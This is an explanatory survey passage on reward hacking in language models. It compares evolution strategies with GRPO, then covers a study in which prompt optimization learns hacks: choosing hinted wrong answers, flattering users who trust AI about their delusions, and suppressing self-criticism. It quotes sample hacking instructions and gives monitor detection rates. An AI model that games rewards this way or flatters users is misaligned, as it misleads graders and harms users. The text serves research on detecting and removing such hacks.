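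Another possible explanation is that each copy gives only its most likely answer, so a nonsense symbol can earn a reward only if the noise makes it the most likely output. GRPO can reinforce the same symbol after sampling it once by chance. The experiment changed both the noise and the sampling, so it can't show which mattered.

It was also very small, with two training questions (the one above and one about whether penguins can fly) and eight more for evaluation.

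The comparison may also depend on how well the researchers tuned GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value, Qiu and colleagues reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.3% accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same model and found 53.0% with evolution strategies and 56.4% with GRPO. They suggest that differences in the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation may explain the disagreement. If such differences can nearly quadruple GRPO's accuracy, they could plausibly change how often it leads to reward hacking.

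### Forgetting and drift

Training with evolution strategies may also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy almost stopped improving after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

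Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward, so the scores $Z_i$ carry no information about them, and each update adds a little random movement. The squared distance from the start should then be about

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

after $T$ updates, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $N$ the number of noisy copies. Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075. Putting these values into the formula gives almost exactly the distances they measured:

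| Tasks completed | Predicted distance | Measured distance, evolution strategies | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula doesn't contain the reward, so nearly all of this movement is unrelated to learning the task. The noise covers a similar distance. With a width of 0.0015 per parameter, each noisy copy is about 95 from the model it came from, over 50 times as far as GRPO moved in the entire experiment.

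The movement had side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of instruction following, evolution strategies gained 2.2 percentage points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues also measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the other three. With evolution strategies, the KL divergence on the other tasks averaged 0.53 times that on the trained task, compared with 0.23 times for GRPO, though the figure for evolution strategies varied greatly between runs. After training on Countdown alone, the model diverged less on that task with evolution strategies (0.21 nats) than with GRPO (0.38 nats), as Qiu and colleagues had found for concise answers. This advantage did not hold across the whole sequence of tasks.

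Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the parameters so far must cause forgetting. In their experiments, evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did but mostly preserved performance on tasks outside the training set. When they reset the large majority of the changes to zero, starting with the smallest, the models kept most of their gains. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, so the same explanation might apply to their MMLU result.

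Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies also keep a model's answers more varied than GRPO does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 45.9% with evolution strategies and to 47.1% with GRPO. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 78.6% to 80.4% with evolution strategies and fell to 77.0% with GRPO. If GRPO narrows a model's answers more, it might also make the model use an exploit more consistently.

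That remains a guess. These three studies trained models to give correct answers and didn't plant loopholes in the reward, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result on nonsense symbols. The evidence that evolution strategies reduce reward hacking in language models still comes mainly from a test with two training questions.

### Searching for instructions instead of parameters

Optimization can also improve the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each question, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies this with an existing method called GEPA. One language model performs the task. A second, stronger model reads ten of its answers with their rewards and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt raises the average reward on the same ten questions, GEPA keeps it and tests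 it on a separate set. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one question, which makes it less likely to get stuck improving a single early idea.

The researchers used three tasks with flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it, and the reward favoured the hinted answer.
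- **Selective flattery.** Simulated users asked about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and a sensible reply otherwise.
- **Word chains.** The model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticize its own links. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a weakness could lower the score.

Searching over prompts did not prevent hacking. The table shows results for the prompts with the highest proxy reward on the black-square version of the hinted questions. The hacking rate counts only cases where hacking was possible.

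| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Selective flattery | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

But anyone can read the hack in the prompt. The black-square prompt contained a rule to choose the marked option whatever the question asked. The word-chain prompt included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

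Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards, using a monitoring model to look for a statement of the hack in each. Among word-chain models that hacked often, the monitor found a statement in the prompt for 93% of hacked answers when the search had explicitly looked for hacks, and for 32% when it hadn't, though the 32% comes from a single run. It found one in the reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning for only 1% of hacked answers.

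The researchers chose hacks simple enough to carry out without reasoning, which puts monitoring of reasoning at a disadvantage. They expect a smaller difference between monitoring reasoning and monitoring prompts for complicated exploits, such as those in code. They also estimate that a stronger monitor would have found the hack in about 75% of the most frequent flatterers' reasoning, rather than 45%, though prompts would still have been easier to monitor.

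The model that rewrites the prompt also affects the search. The models tested seemed reluctant to propose reward hacks, probably because of their safety training. Without encouragement to look for hacks, only one of nine searches on selective flattery produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%, and the same was true of word chains. On the hinted questions, however, encouragement made little difference to how often prompts described the hack. This reluctance may offer some protection against exploits that the model recognizes as wrong, but the protection depends on which model rewrites the prompt.

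### Deleting the hack

Once the hack is in the instructions, someone can remove it without retraining the model. Biddulph and Carroll had another language model do this in place of a person. In one flattery prompt, it deleted the rule to affirm trusting users and kept the advice on answering sceptical ones, so the remaining instructions applied to everybody. On all three tasks, deletion lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate, and raised the true reward.

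The results for word chains show how much the editor needs to know:

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After optimization | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| After deletion, with a description of this hack | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| After deletion, with only a general definition of reward hacking | 0.412 | 43.4% |

With only the general definition, the editor didn't identify instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as hacks, because the definition didn't include the fact that every user had asked for criticism. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Deletion adds information about what the designers want, so the improvement in true reward doesn't come from prompt search alone. Prompt search makes that information easy to apply because an editor can find and delete a single sentence in a prompt, which isn't possible in a model's billions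 of parameters.

Some hacks survived the editing. One prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy answers from the script more often. Another kept a suggestion to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID", and this led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A fault that the model already has also doesn't need to be in the prompt. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized itself regardless of its instructions, so the optimized prompts didn't have to forbid criticism.

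Prompts hold less information than parameters, and on two of the three tasks no prompt matched the proxy reward that reinforcement learning achieved. Reinforcement learning also needed 20 to 160 times as many answers to reach that reward, so a search over prompts could be a quick check before a long training run. Showing the prompt writer answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward on word chains by about 0.18, which suggests that the method can also help developers find out what such a model has learned. They could then correct the reward itself, for example by removing the model's comments on its word chains before the grader reads them.
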